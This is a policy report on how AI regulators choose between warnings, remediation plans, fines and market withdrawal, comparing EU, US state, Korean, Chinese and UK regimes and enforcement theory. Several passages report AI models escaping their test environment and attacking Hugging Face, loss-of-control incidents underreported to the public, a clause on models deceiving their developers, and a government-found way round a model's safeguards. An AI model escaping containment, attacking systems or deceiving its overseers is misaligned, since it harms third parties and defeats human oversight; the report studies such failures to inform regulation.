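# How AI Safety Regulators Should Choose Between Warnings, Remediation Plans and Enforcement

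## What counts as a failure, and what are the possible responses?

AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to assess the severe harms those models could cause and to keep the risk down. These laws are new. California's took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from 2 August (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). When a company falls short, the regulator has to choose among responses ranging from asking the company a question to taking its product off the market.

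Suppose a company's published safety rules promise that, before every release, its staff will test whether the new model can break into a protected computer network without human help. The company skips the test for one model because its engineers think it differs little from the last one, which passed. It releases the model on a Monday, and on Thursday a former employee tells the regulator about the skipped test. Nobody has reported any harm, and several million people are already using the model.

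The regulator could write to the company and ask what happened. It could issue a warning and let the company decide what to do next, require it to run the test by a set date, or seek a fine in court. It could also order the model offline until the results are in, because a model that can break into networks may do damage during a legal dispute. Each of these responses is defensible, and knowing only that the company skipped the test is not enough to choose between them.

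### Models, developers and safety frameworks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It says "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper concedes that this definition is too imprecise for a statute. Legislators have instead used the amount of computation that went into training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European threshold for safety duties is a tenth of that, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

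A frontier AI developer ("developer" for short) is a company that trains frontier AI models, as opposed to one that builds, say, a travel app on another company's model.

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that studies such risks, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must take extra precautions. Nine specified when staff would test models, and eight named conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.

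These documents began as voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If the company in the constructed case is that large, it broke California law by skipping the test, even though legislators never required that particular test.

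### Four kinds of failure

A failure is a breach of a legal duty, a departure from the developer's safety framework, or a safeguard that proves inadequate. The kind of failure strongly affects what a regulator has to prove and how urgently.

Missing paperwork seems the mildest failure. The developer has done the safety work but has not published or filed a document the law requires. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the release of a new model. If the company in the constructed case had run its test but forgotten the summary, this would have been its only failure, and the regulator could have proved the omission by checking the company's website. However, a missing document does not show whether the developer did the underlying work.

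The skipped test is a departure from the developer's own framework. Real cases have come close to this. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article based on tracking by the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes Google's February 2026 update to its Deep Think reasoning mode. The update scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones.

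The meaning of a company's promise may be unclear even when the facts are not in doubt. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which it believed the model lacked. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the company also called its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. A regulator who alleges that a company broke its framework may therefore have to argue about what the company's own text means. The company may also lawfully rewrite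 that text if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer can also follow its framework to the letter and still not protect anyone. For example, the model could pass a network test that was too easy. Gallagher puts Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework near this category. She says the company wrote it to satisfy SB 53, and that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, which would make it hard to breach. California's penalty clause, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to comply with one's own framework, but not honest compliance with a weak framework. The European Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Kodama and Chen point out that a signatory's security measures must be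 adequate to stop the attackers it has undertaken to stop. A regulator needs engineers as well as lawyers to prove that those measures are inadequate.

The remaining kind of failure is an incident that caused harm or nearly did. The best-known one began in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part in an intrusion lasting roughly two and a half days. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should also report "near misses", meaning harms that did not materialise.

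An incident is strong evidence that a safeguard was inadequate, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law. Some legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official answered that it does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Under SB 53, a cyberattack that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage could count as a reportable "critical safety incident" only through a clause about models that deceive their own developers. One event can also involve several kinds of failure. After the July attack, critics told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have met OpenAI's Critical threshold. If they did, and the matching safeguards were missing, OpenAI also departed from its framework.

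### The responses, in order of force

The table lists the responses from least to most legal compulsion. Scholars of regulation often draw such a list as an "enforcement pyramid", which is broad at the bottom because regulators use the mild responses most. The standard of proof varies by statute, so the third column gives only the general pattern.

| Response | What it demands | Proof it needs | Cost to the developer | Cost to the regulator |
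|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Documents or answers by a date | A reason to ask; no finding of failure | Staff time; disclosure of sensitive material | Time, while any danger continues |
| Advice | Nothing; it explains the duty or a good way to meet it | None | Very little | Expert staff; embarrassment if the advice proves wrong |
| Warning | Correction of a failure, with no penalty or restriction | Enough evidence to name the failure | Reputation, if public; a mark on its record | Credibility, if nothing follows |
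| Remediation plan | Dated corrective steps, with checks on completion | Evidence of the failure and of its cause | Engineering work; perhaps later releases | Weeks or months of checking |
| Binding order | A specific act, or an end to one | A legal basis that survives a challenge | Loss of choice; sanctions for disobedience | Litigation; blame if the ordered fix is wrong |
| Fine | Money | Proof of a past breach | The sum and the publicity | Litigation, often slow |
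| Restriction or withdrawal | Limits on use, or removal from the market | Strong evidence that continued use is unlawful or dangerous | Lost revenue and customers | Litigation; complaints from users who lose a useful tool |
| Emergency measure | A temporary restriction, at once | Credible signs of serious harm, short of a full finding | The same losses, with little chance to object first | A high risk of error; a duty to review quickly |

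Enforcement means using legal compulsion, which covers every response from the binding order down, as well as court action. Escalation means moving to a stronger response because a weaker one failed or the facts got worse.

A request for information is an odd first item in a list of responses, because it investigates a possible failure and does not establish one, but in practice regulators begin there. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the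 AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Late in the year the Commission had still sent nothing stronger, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

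California moved faster. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena (a request the recipient may not refuse) on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. When it served the subpoena, his office was still trying to determine whether the company had failed in its legal responsibilities, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

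In the hypothetical case, the regulator might request information within two days and learn that the company had run an equivalent test under another name. Advice would make sense if the framework was unclear about which releases needed the test. With a warning, the regulator would tell the company that it had broken its promise and should keep it. Under a remediation plan, the company would run the test within ten days, publish the result, change its release procedure so that nobody can ship a model with a test outstanding, and let an outside evaluator confirm the change.

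A more coercive response is not always worse for the company. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with a $730 billion valuation for OpenAI. A company of that size might well prefer the maximum fine to an order that keeps its new model off the market for a month.

The bottom row breaks the table's pattern in a different way, because an emergency measure is the most severe response but rests on less proof than a fine. The nearest real example came from export-control law. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which it had released days before, and from its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify anyone's nationality, so it removed access for everybody, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports second-hand that the company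 had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic objected that the government had found only a narrow way round the model's safeguards, which exposed minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. That is one side's description of the evidence, but a regulator that acts before a full finding should expect similar objections. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, according to The Geek, relaying Politico, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its detection of risks, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious activity, commitments that resemble a remediation plan.

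### Stopping, repairing and punishing

Regulators can and often should combine these responses. A regulator may want to stop a danger, repair its cause or punish a breach, and no single response does all three well. In the constructed case, taking the model offline stops the danger but leaves in place the release procedure that let staff skip a test. A remediation plan fixes the procedure but doesn't penalize the breach. A fine alone punishes the company, but millions of people keep using an untested model.

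California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, pursues all of these aims. Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and abate a "public nuisance", a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed 27 to the public. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, and the court orders and the claim on profits would matter far more. Another way of counting could produce a much larger sum.

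According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. If the safeguards are stronger, there may be less left to stop and repair, but that does less to answer a demand for punishment. Bonta had made the same distinction months earlier, when he was investigating another developer, xAI, over sexualised images. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* relays his remarks to Reuters that a company isn't forgiven for what it did just because it stops.

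The aims also require different evidence. A regulator must prove what happened before it can punish, but to stop a danger it needs a well-founded view of what could happen next, which it can form long before a case for a fine is ready. A regulator that treats the two as one decision will tend to delay acting on the danger until it can prove the case for a fine.

### The criteria for choosing

Severity is how much harm a failure caused or could cause, and how likely that harm is. In the constructed case, it depends on what the skipped test would have found. Time to harm is how long serious harm could take to follow if nothing changes, which is short for a model that millions of people can already use. Developer discretion is the developer's freedom to choose how it meets a safety duty. California's law leaves this freedom wide while public bodies check the results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer,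 Bateman and colleagues, 2026) sets out this approach. Conduct is how the developer behaved before and after the failure, including whether it reported the problem itself or, as in this case, left a former employee to do so.

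## What powers do AI regulators have now?

In late 2026 the European Commission had the fullest set of legal powers over frontier developers. It could demand documents, test a model itself, require a repair, fine the developer or take the model off the European market. Most other authorities had only some of these powers. California's SB 53, for instance, provides only for a fine, so an official who wants a remediation plan has to find the power to demand one in another law.

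### The European sequence

The EU's AI Act applies to "providers" of general-purpose models, which here means developers. The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk". According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Commission's powers are in four articles of the AI Act: 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (measures) and 101 (fines). The AI Office usually talks to the developer before using any of them. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Starting with dialogue is a policy rather than a legal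 requirement, since under Article 91 the AI Office "may" hold a structured dialogue before it sends a request but does not have to.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, a request for information from the European Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer must supply and by when, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can ask for the safety documentation that the Act already requires developers to keep, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt a request.

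The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler warns was misleading. The title could confuse lawyers too because, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, companies need not answer a "simple" request about certain AI *systems* (products built on models), although they risk a fine if they answer falsely. The rule for the models themselves is stricter. Under Article 91 the developer "shall supply" the information, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't.

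If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. In the case of the skipped test, it could run the network test itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn which tests the AI Office runs and prepare its next model for them.

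The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work, but it has to consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. This check matters because the field is small, and many of the people able to test a frontier model have worked for the companies that build them.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a repair. The Commission can "request" that a developer comply with its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This report treats such a request as a binding order because a developer that ignores it can be fined under Article 101.

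As legislators adopted it in 2024, the article lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Restriction, withdrawal or recall only has to meet the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand better safeguards but not before it can take the model off the market, which makes the milder response slower to prepare. A court would probably still want strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU measures have to be proportionate.

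A developer can avoid an order by proposing commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such commitments are the closest thing in the AI Act to a remediation plan. In the constructed case, the company could offer the late test and the new release procedure as commitments, which the Commission could make legally binding.

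None of the four articles provides for a formal warning. The AI Office can tell a developer during a dialogue that it sees a failure, and presumably does so often, but this has no defined legal effect and need not become public.

### When the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher cap once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million for a failure that would cost it at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

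The Commission can fine a developer only if it shows that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose fines for breaching the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer a request for information or giving a misleading answer, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The fault requirement applies only to fines, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still released a dangerous model might escape a fine, but the Commission could require it to fix or withdraw the model.

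In the hypothetical case, fault would be easy to prove because the engineers chose to skip the test. The dispute would be over whether the Act required that particular test or let the company rely on the previous model's results.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, with due regard to proportionality and appropriateness. It must also take into account any commitments made binding under Article 93 or made in a code of practice. The article on fines does not say whether these commitments should raise or lower the amount. A developer could argue that signing the code showed good faith, and the Commission could answer that breaking a commitment is worse than never making one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, as Punto Informatico notes, so the question could arise in the first cases.

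The list in Article 101 does not include whether the developer reported the failure itself or how quickly harm could have followed, though many people would expect both to matter. The Commission could consider self-reporting under "appropriateness", but a developer deciding whether to report a failure cannot calculate what it would gain. The Court of Justice can review any fine in full and can cancel, reduce or increase it.

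### From opening a case to closing it

EU law allows the European Commission to address a danger before deciding whether to punish anyone for it. A fine requires formal proceedings, but under the Commission's implementing regulation, it can request information, evaluate a model and require measures before proceedings open. It can also order interim measures at that stage if delay risks serious damage.

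After the Commission opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings, it must send the findings to the developer and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. The regulation sets no deadline that the Commission must then decide by, so the 21-day minimum is a poor guide to how long a whole case will take.

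If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. It may reopen the case later, and the regulation gives examples of when: the measures proved ineffective, the developer broke its binding commitments, the decision to close rested on false or incomplete information, or the model's systemic risks changed significantly. Without this power, accepting a promised repair would be risky, because the developer could do nothing once the case was closed.

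The time limits also favour a mild start. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but this period restarts whenever it requests information, asks for access to a model, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can therefore begin with questions or a dialogue and still fine the developer if that fails.

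### The first requests, and what followed

Sources disagree about when the Commission sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, dates them to 24 August 2026, but the note on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for the first requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them. The confusion may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests on the weekend of 29 August. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, but its confirmation does not establish when they were sent (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

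The Commission sent the letters to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to AFP. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data. The note on Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, which is harder to reconcile with the Commission's total. On 9 October she confirmed that the Commission had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, among others, for information, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

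The safety questions covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how the companies monitor use after release. In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She told TVN24 that the Commission also enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work. This goes a little beyond fact-finding, because the guidance also advises developers and will make it harder for them to claim later that they did not know what the AI Office expected.

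The Commission already takes conduct into account, as its copyright letters show. According to the note on Mondaq, these formal demands went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in the voluntary, informal dialogues.

After the summer's attacks, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. Sources told Bloomberg that the Commission wrote to the two companies in October and asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific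 Panel*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by December the Commission was planning to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The legal dispute over models still in testing may partly explain the caution. Those who doubt that the AI Act covers these models cite its research exemption, and the Commission responds by basing the breach on the model's escape. Bloomberg's sources suggest another theory, under which the breach would be the developer's failure to assess risk properly during internal research. This theory would cover more cases, because it could apply to a developer with poor containment even if its model had not yet escaped. But it would also narrow the research exemption more, making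 it easier to challenge in court.

### The American states

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and he must do so in court. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the statute does not let that office order a fix. It also does not require the Attorney General to give a developer time to correct a violation before he sues.

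Because SB 53 offers only money, Bonta had to use laws not written for AI to ask for a repair in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The court orders he wants rest partly on the centuries-old doctrine of public nuisance. The $2,500 he seeks per violation matches the maximum in California's general law on unfair competition, which also allows courts to prohibit unlawful business practices.

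A drawback of this route is that a judge, rather than a technical agency, would hear both sides' lawyers and decide what OpenAI must change. The judge could appoint an expert, and the parties could agree on a detailed settlement, but no public body in California has a power like the one in Article 93 to assess a developer's safeguards and require specific improvements.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General will be able to sue large developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 has no such increase for repeat violations, though even $3 million is little to a company with billions in revenue. The Act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the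 agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers.

To make a developer fix a failure, New York's Attorney General could also use an older law, Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which allows her to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. A single skipped test might not meet that condition. With Illinois' SB 315 as well, a developer that sells across the country may have to answer to several states for the same failure.

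### A federal bill

A 22 July 2026 draft of US Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* would add a federal regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This would close the gap that SB 53 leaves for weak frameworks.

The bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their frameworks. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, it adds independent verification organisations, which the Under Secretary would license to judge whether a developer's safeguards are *adequate*. Each organisation would have to explain in its licence application how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer carried it out.

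The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore put its concerns in writing. It might also recommend more fixes than a model needs, since the developer would bear the cost.

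Under the draft's unusual test, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A very useful model could therefore lawfully carry more risk than a less useful one. That may make economic sense, but the verifier must then estimate benefits as well as dangers, and the developer will always know more about the benefits and have reason to exaggerate them.

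The bill also counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident in its own right, so the attack on Hugging Face would qualify more easily than it does under SB 53.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The Ministry of Science and ICT can order a company to stop or correct any violation it finds.

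A company that neglects these safety duties, such as risk management, breaks the law but can be fined only if it then disobeys a corrective order. The Act's other fines are for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI and for failing to appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would worry more about the order itself, and the publicity around it, than about the fine.

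This approach works well for a missing document, which a company can still produce late. It works less well when a failure has already caused harm, such as a break-in, that an order to correct cannot undo. A company that knows it won't be penalized for a first violation also has less reason to prevent one.

China has no single statute on frontier AI. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public but exclude research that has not reached the public. Where a violation also breaks another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law, that law sets the penalty. Otherwise officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses, or without waiting for a refusal if the circumstances are serious.

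China's Administrative Penalty Law classes a warning as a penalty, so a warning there is more serious than the word suggests elsewhere. Under the same law, officials cannot penalize a company for a minor violation that it corrected promptly and that caused no harm. They can choose not to penalize a first offender that caused only slight harm and corrected the violation promptly. These general rules give more guidance on when to be lenient than the AI Act or SB 53 does.

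The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but only with the developers' agreement. If it found that a company had skipped a promised test, it could tell the company, advise ministers or publish its findings, but it could not compel the company to run the test. Other British regulators could act if the failure also broke another law, such as data-protection law.

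### What each regime allows

The table covers laws in force or due to take effect in January 2027. It leaves out general powers, such as suing for public nuisance, that an attorney general could use against any business.

| Regime | Responses in its text | Criteria in its text |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Request for information; evaluation; binding repair or commitments; restriction, withdrawal or recall; fine; interim measures | For fines: intent or negligence; nature, gravity and duration; proportionality; commitments. For interim measures: urgency and risk of serious damage |
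| California, SB 53 | Civil penalty through the courts | Severity of the violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Civil penalty through the courts | Whether the violation is a repeat |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Investigation; order to stop or correct; fine | For safety duties: whether the company disobeyed an order |
| China, interim measures | Warning; public criticism; order to correct; suspension; penalties under other laws | Seriousness; refusal to correct |
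| United Kingdom | Testing by agreement; advice | None |

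## Should cooperative developers be treated more leniently?

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each skip a safety test they promised to run. Alpha notices the mistake, tells the regulator the next morning and runs the test that week. Beta says nothing, and when the regulator asks, Beta's lawyers respond with an argument about the meaning of the word "release". Most people would go easier on Alpha, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies whether the regulator should.

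If regulators go easier on Alpha, developers may learn that an apology is enough and have less reason to run the test in the first place. Scholars and regulators have argued for decades about how lenient to be, mostly in industries older than AI. Some think companies obey the law only under threat, while others think most companies will comply if officials explain what is wrong and ask them to fix it.

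### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that a regulator should start with persuasion, move to harsher responses only if the company doesn't cooperate, and ease off again when it does. They draw this as a pyramid. In their example, persuasion is at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The layers can vary by industry, but there must be several.

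They put persuasion first partly because it takes fewer resources than prosecution. An inspectorate that prosecutes every mine it visits will have less time for inspections. They also think punishment can backfire. Braithwaite had interviewed managers and watched inspections in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and he often saw managers agree to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, they said it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Managers like these resent an inspector who treats them as cheats, and may stop policing themselves.

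Friendly inspectors also learn more. Mine safety managers would privately tell an inspector about a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and add that head office would pay if the inspector insisted. An AI developer's safety researchers could do the same if their managers had refused them time for testing, but they are unlikely to confide in an official who arrives with a subpoena.

Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives another reason that fits AI well. Where technology changes too fast for detailed rules, regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion because there is often no precise rule to enforce.

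However, persuasion alone invites abuse. Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. These are one official's impressions rather than measurements, but they explain why Ayres and Braithwaite want a severe sanction at the top of their enforcement pyramid.

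Regulators need intermediate penalties as well as severe ones. If a broadcasting regulator's only real power is to take a television station off the air, the station can ignore it over a minor breach, because everyone knows the regulator won't go that far. Intermediate penalties also discourage stalling, since a company that can delay a costly repair by negotiating will do so unless the delay brings a harsher response.

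By this reasoning, the European Commission is in a good position, because each of its powers makes the milder ones more persuasive. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General almost no powers beyond the mildest, so his best threat is a lawsuit under the state's older and broader laws.

Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the harsher a regulator's maximum sanction, the less often it will need to impose any sanction. Their evidence is suggestive at most. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague found that one group, which included the central bank, had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The data did not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others, and an agency may also leave its powers unused because it is timid or too close to the industry.

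### A game with many rounds

The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar conclusion without assuming that companies have a conscience. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), he treats regulation as a game between an agency and a company that cares only about its costs. In his example, a factory that emits sulphur can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The agency can be flexible, overlooking technical breaches if the factory finds a better way to cut pollution, or strict, insisting on every rule. The table shows the sulphur removed and the factory's costs in each case, as Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce them.

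| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | 100 tons removed; costs $2 million | 125 tons removed; costs $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons removed; costs $1 million | 75 tons removed; costs $3 million |

If the factory and the agency deal with each other only once, the factory saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the factory evades, the agency is strict, and the agency removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. Both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million, but neither can trust the other enough to cooperate.

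Now suppose the agency and the factory meet every year and the agency plays "tit-for-tat". It is flexible in the first year, and after that it is flexible if the factory complied the year before and strict if it evaded. A factory that evades this year saves $1 million. If it goes back to complying next year, it pays $4 million instead of $2 million because the agency is strict, and the year after that the agency is flexible again. Evasion therefore saves $1 million now but costs an extra $2 million a year later, so it is worthwhile only if the factory gives next year less than half the weight it gives this year. The threshold is the same for a factory that evades every year.

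How much weight a company gives to future dealings with its regulator depends partly on how likely it thinks those dealings are. A stable chemicals company expects to deal with its regulator for decades. An AI developer may not think that far ahead if its managers believe that the next model will decide who leads the industry, or that the company will run out of money unless it launches by spring. A tit-for-tat strategy would then have much less influence on the developer, however patiently the regulator applied it.

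The agency also has to know what the factory did. With the figures in the table, tit-for-tat stops working if the agency detects fewer than half of all evasions, because an expected loss of less than $1 million next year cannot outweigh a certain gain of $1 million now. An AI regulator may never learn of a skipped test unless somebody reports it. It can make up for poor detection with larger penalties. Scholz (1997) later stressed in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* that the largest penalty must outweigh any short-term temptation to cheat.

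A regulator can also cheat, by punishing a developer that is cooperating. Suppose a developer replaces a promised test with a harder one that reveals more about the model. A flexible regulator would accept the change. Fining the developer for departing from its framework would teach developers to run the easier test.

Ayres and Braithwaite admit that cooperation and corruption both grow when the same few officials deal with the same few companies for years, especially if many of the officials come from the industry. Officials in that position may start to see things the industry's way, or take bribes. Frontier AI fits this description closely because it has few developers and a small pool of experts.

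Rotating officials between posts is the usual remedy for corruption, but it ends the long relationships on which cooperation depends. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead bring in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, with access to the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator. In AI, this could be a watchdog such as the Midas Project. However, a developer's answers about how it protects its model weights would also be useful to a thief. The regulator could withhold technical details and give the watchdog only the terms of a settlement and the reasons for it, but the watchdog would then find it harder to judge whether the settlement was any good.

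### When a breach still pays

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, a company complies only if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, is larger than what it would gain from a breach. The theory leaves out both good faith and long relationships between companies and regulators.

A developer with a turnover of $40 billion would face a fine of at most $1.2 billion under the AI Act's 3% cap. If there is a 25% chance that the regulator will discover the breach and prove it, the expected fine is at most $300 million.

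Whether skipping a test is profitable depends on how much the developer gains. If it saves only $5 million in staff time and computing, the risk is not worth it. But if it lets the developer launch a month before its rival and earn an extra $500 million, the breach is still worth $200 million on average after accounting for the chance of the largest possible fine. The chance of detection would have to rise to about 42% to cancel that gain. A breach worth more than $1.2 billion would be profitable even if detection were certain.

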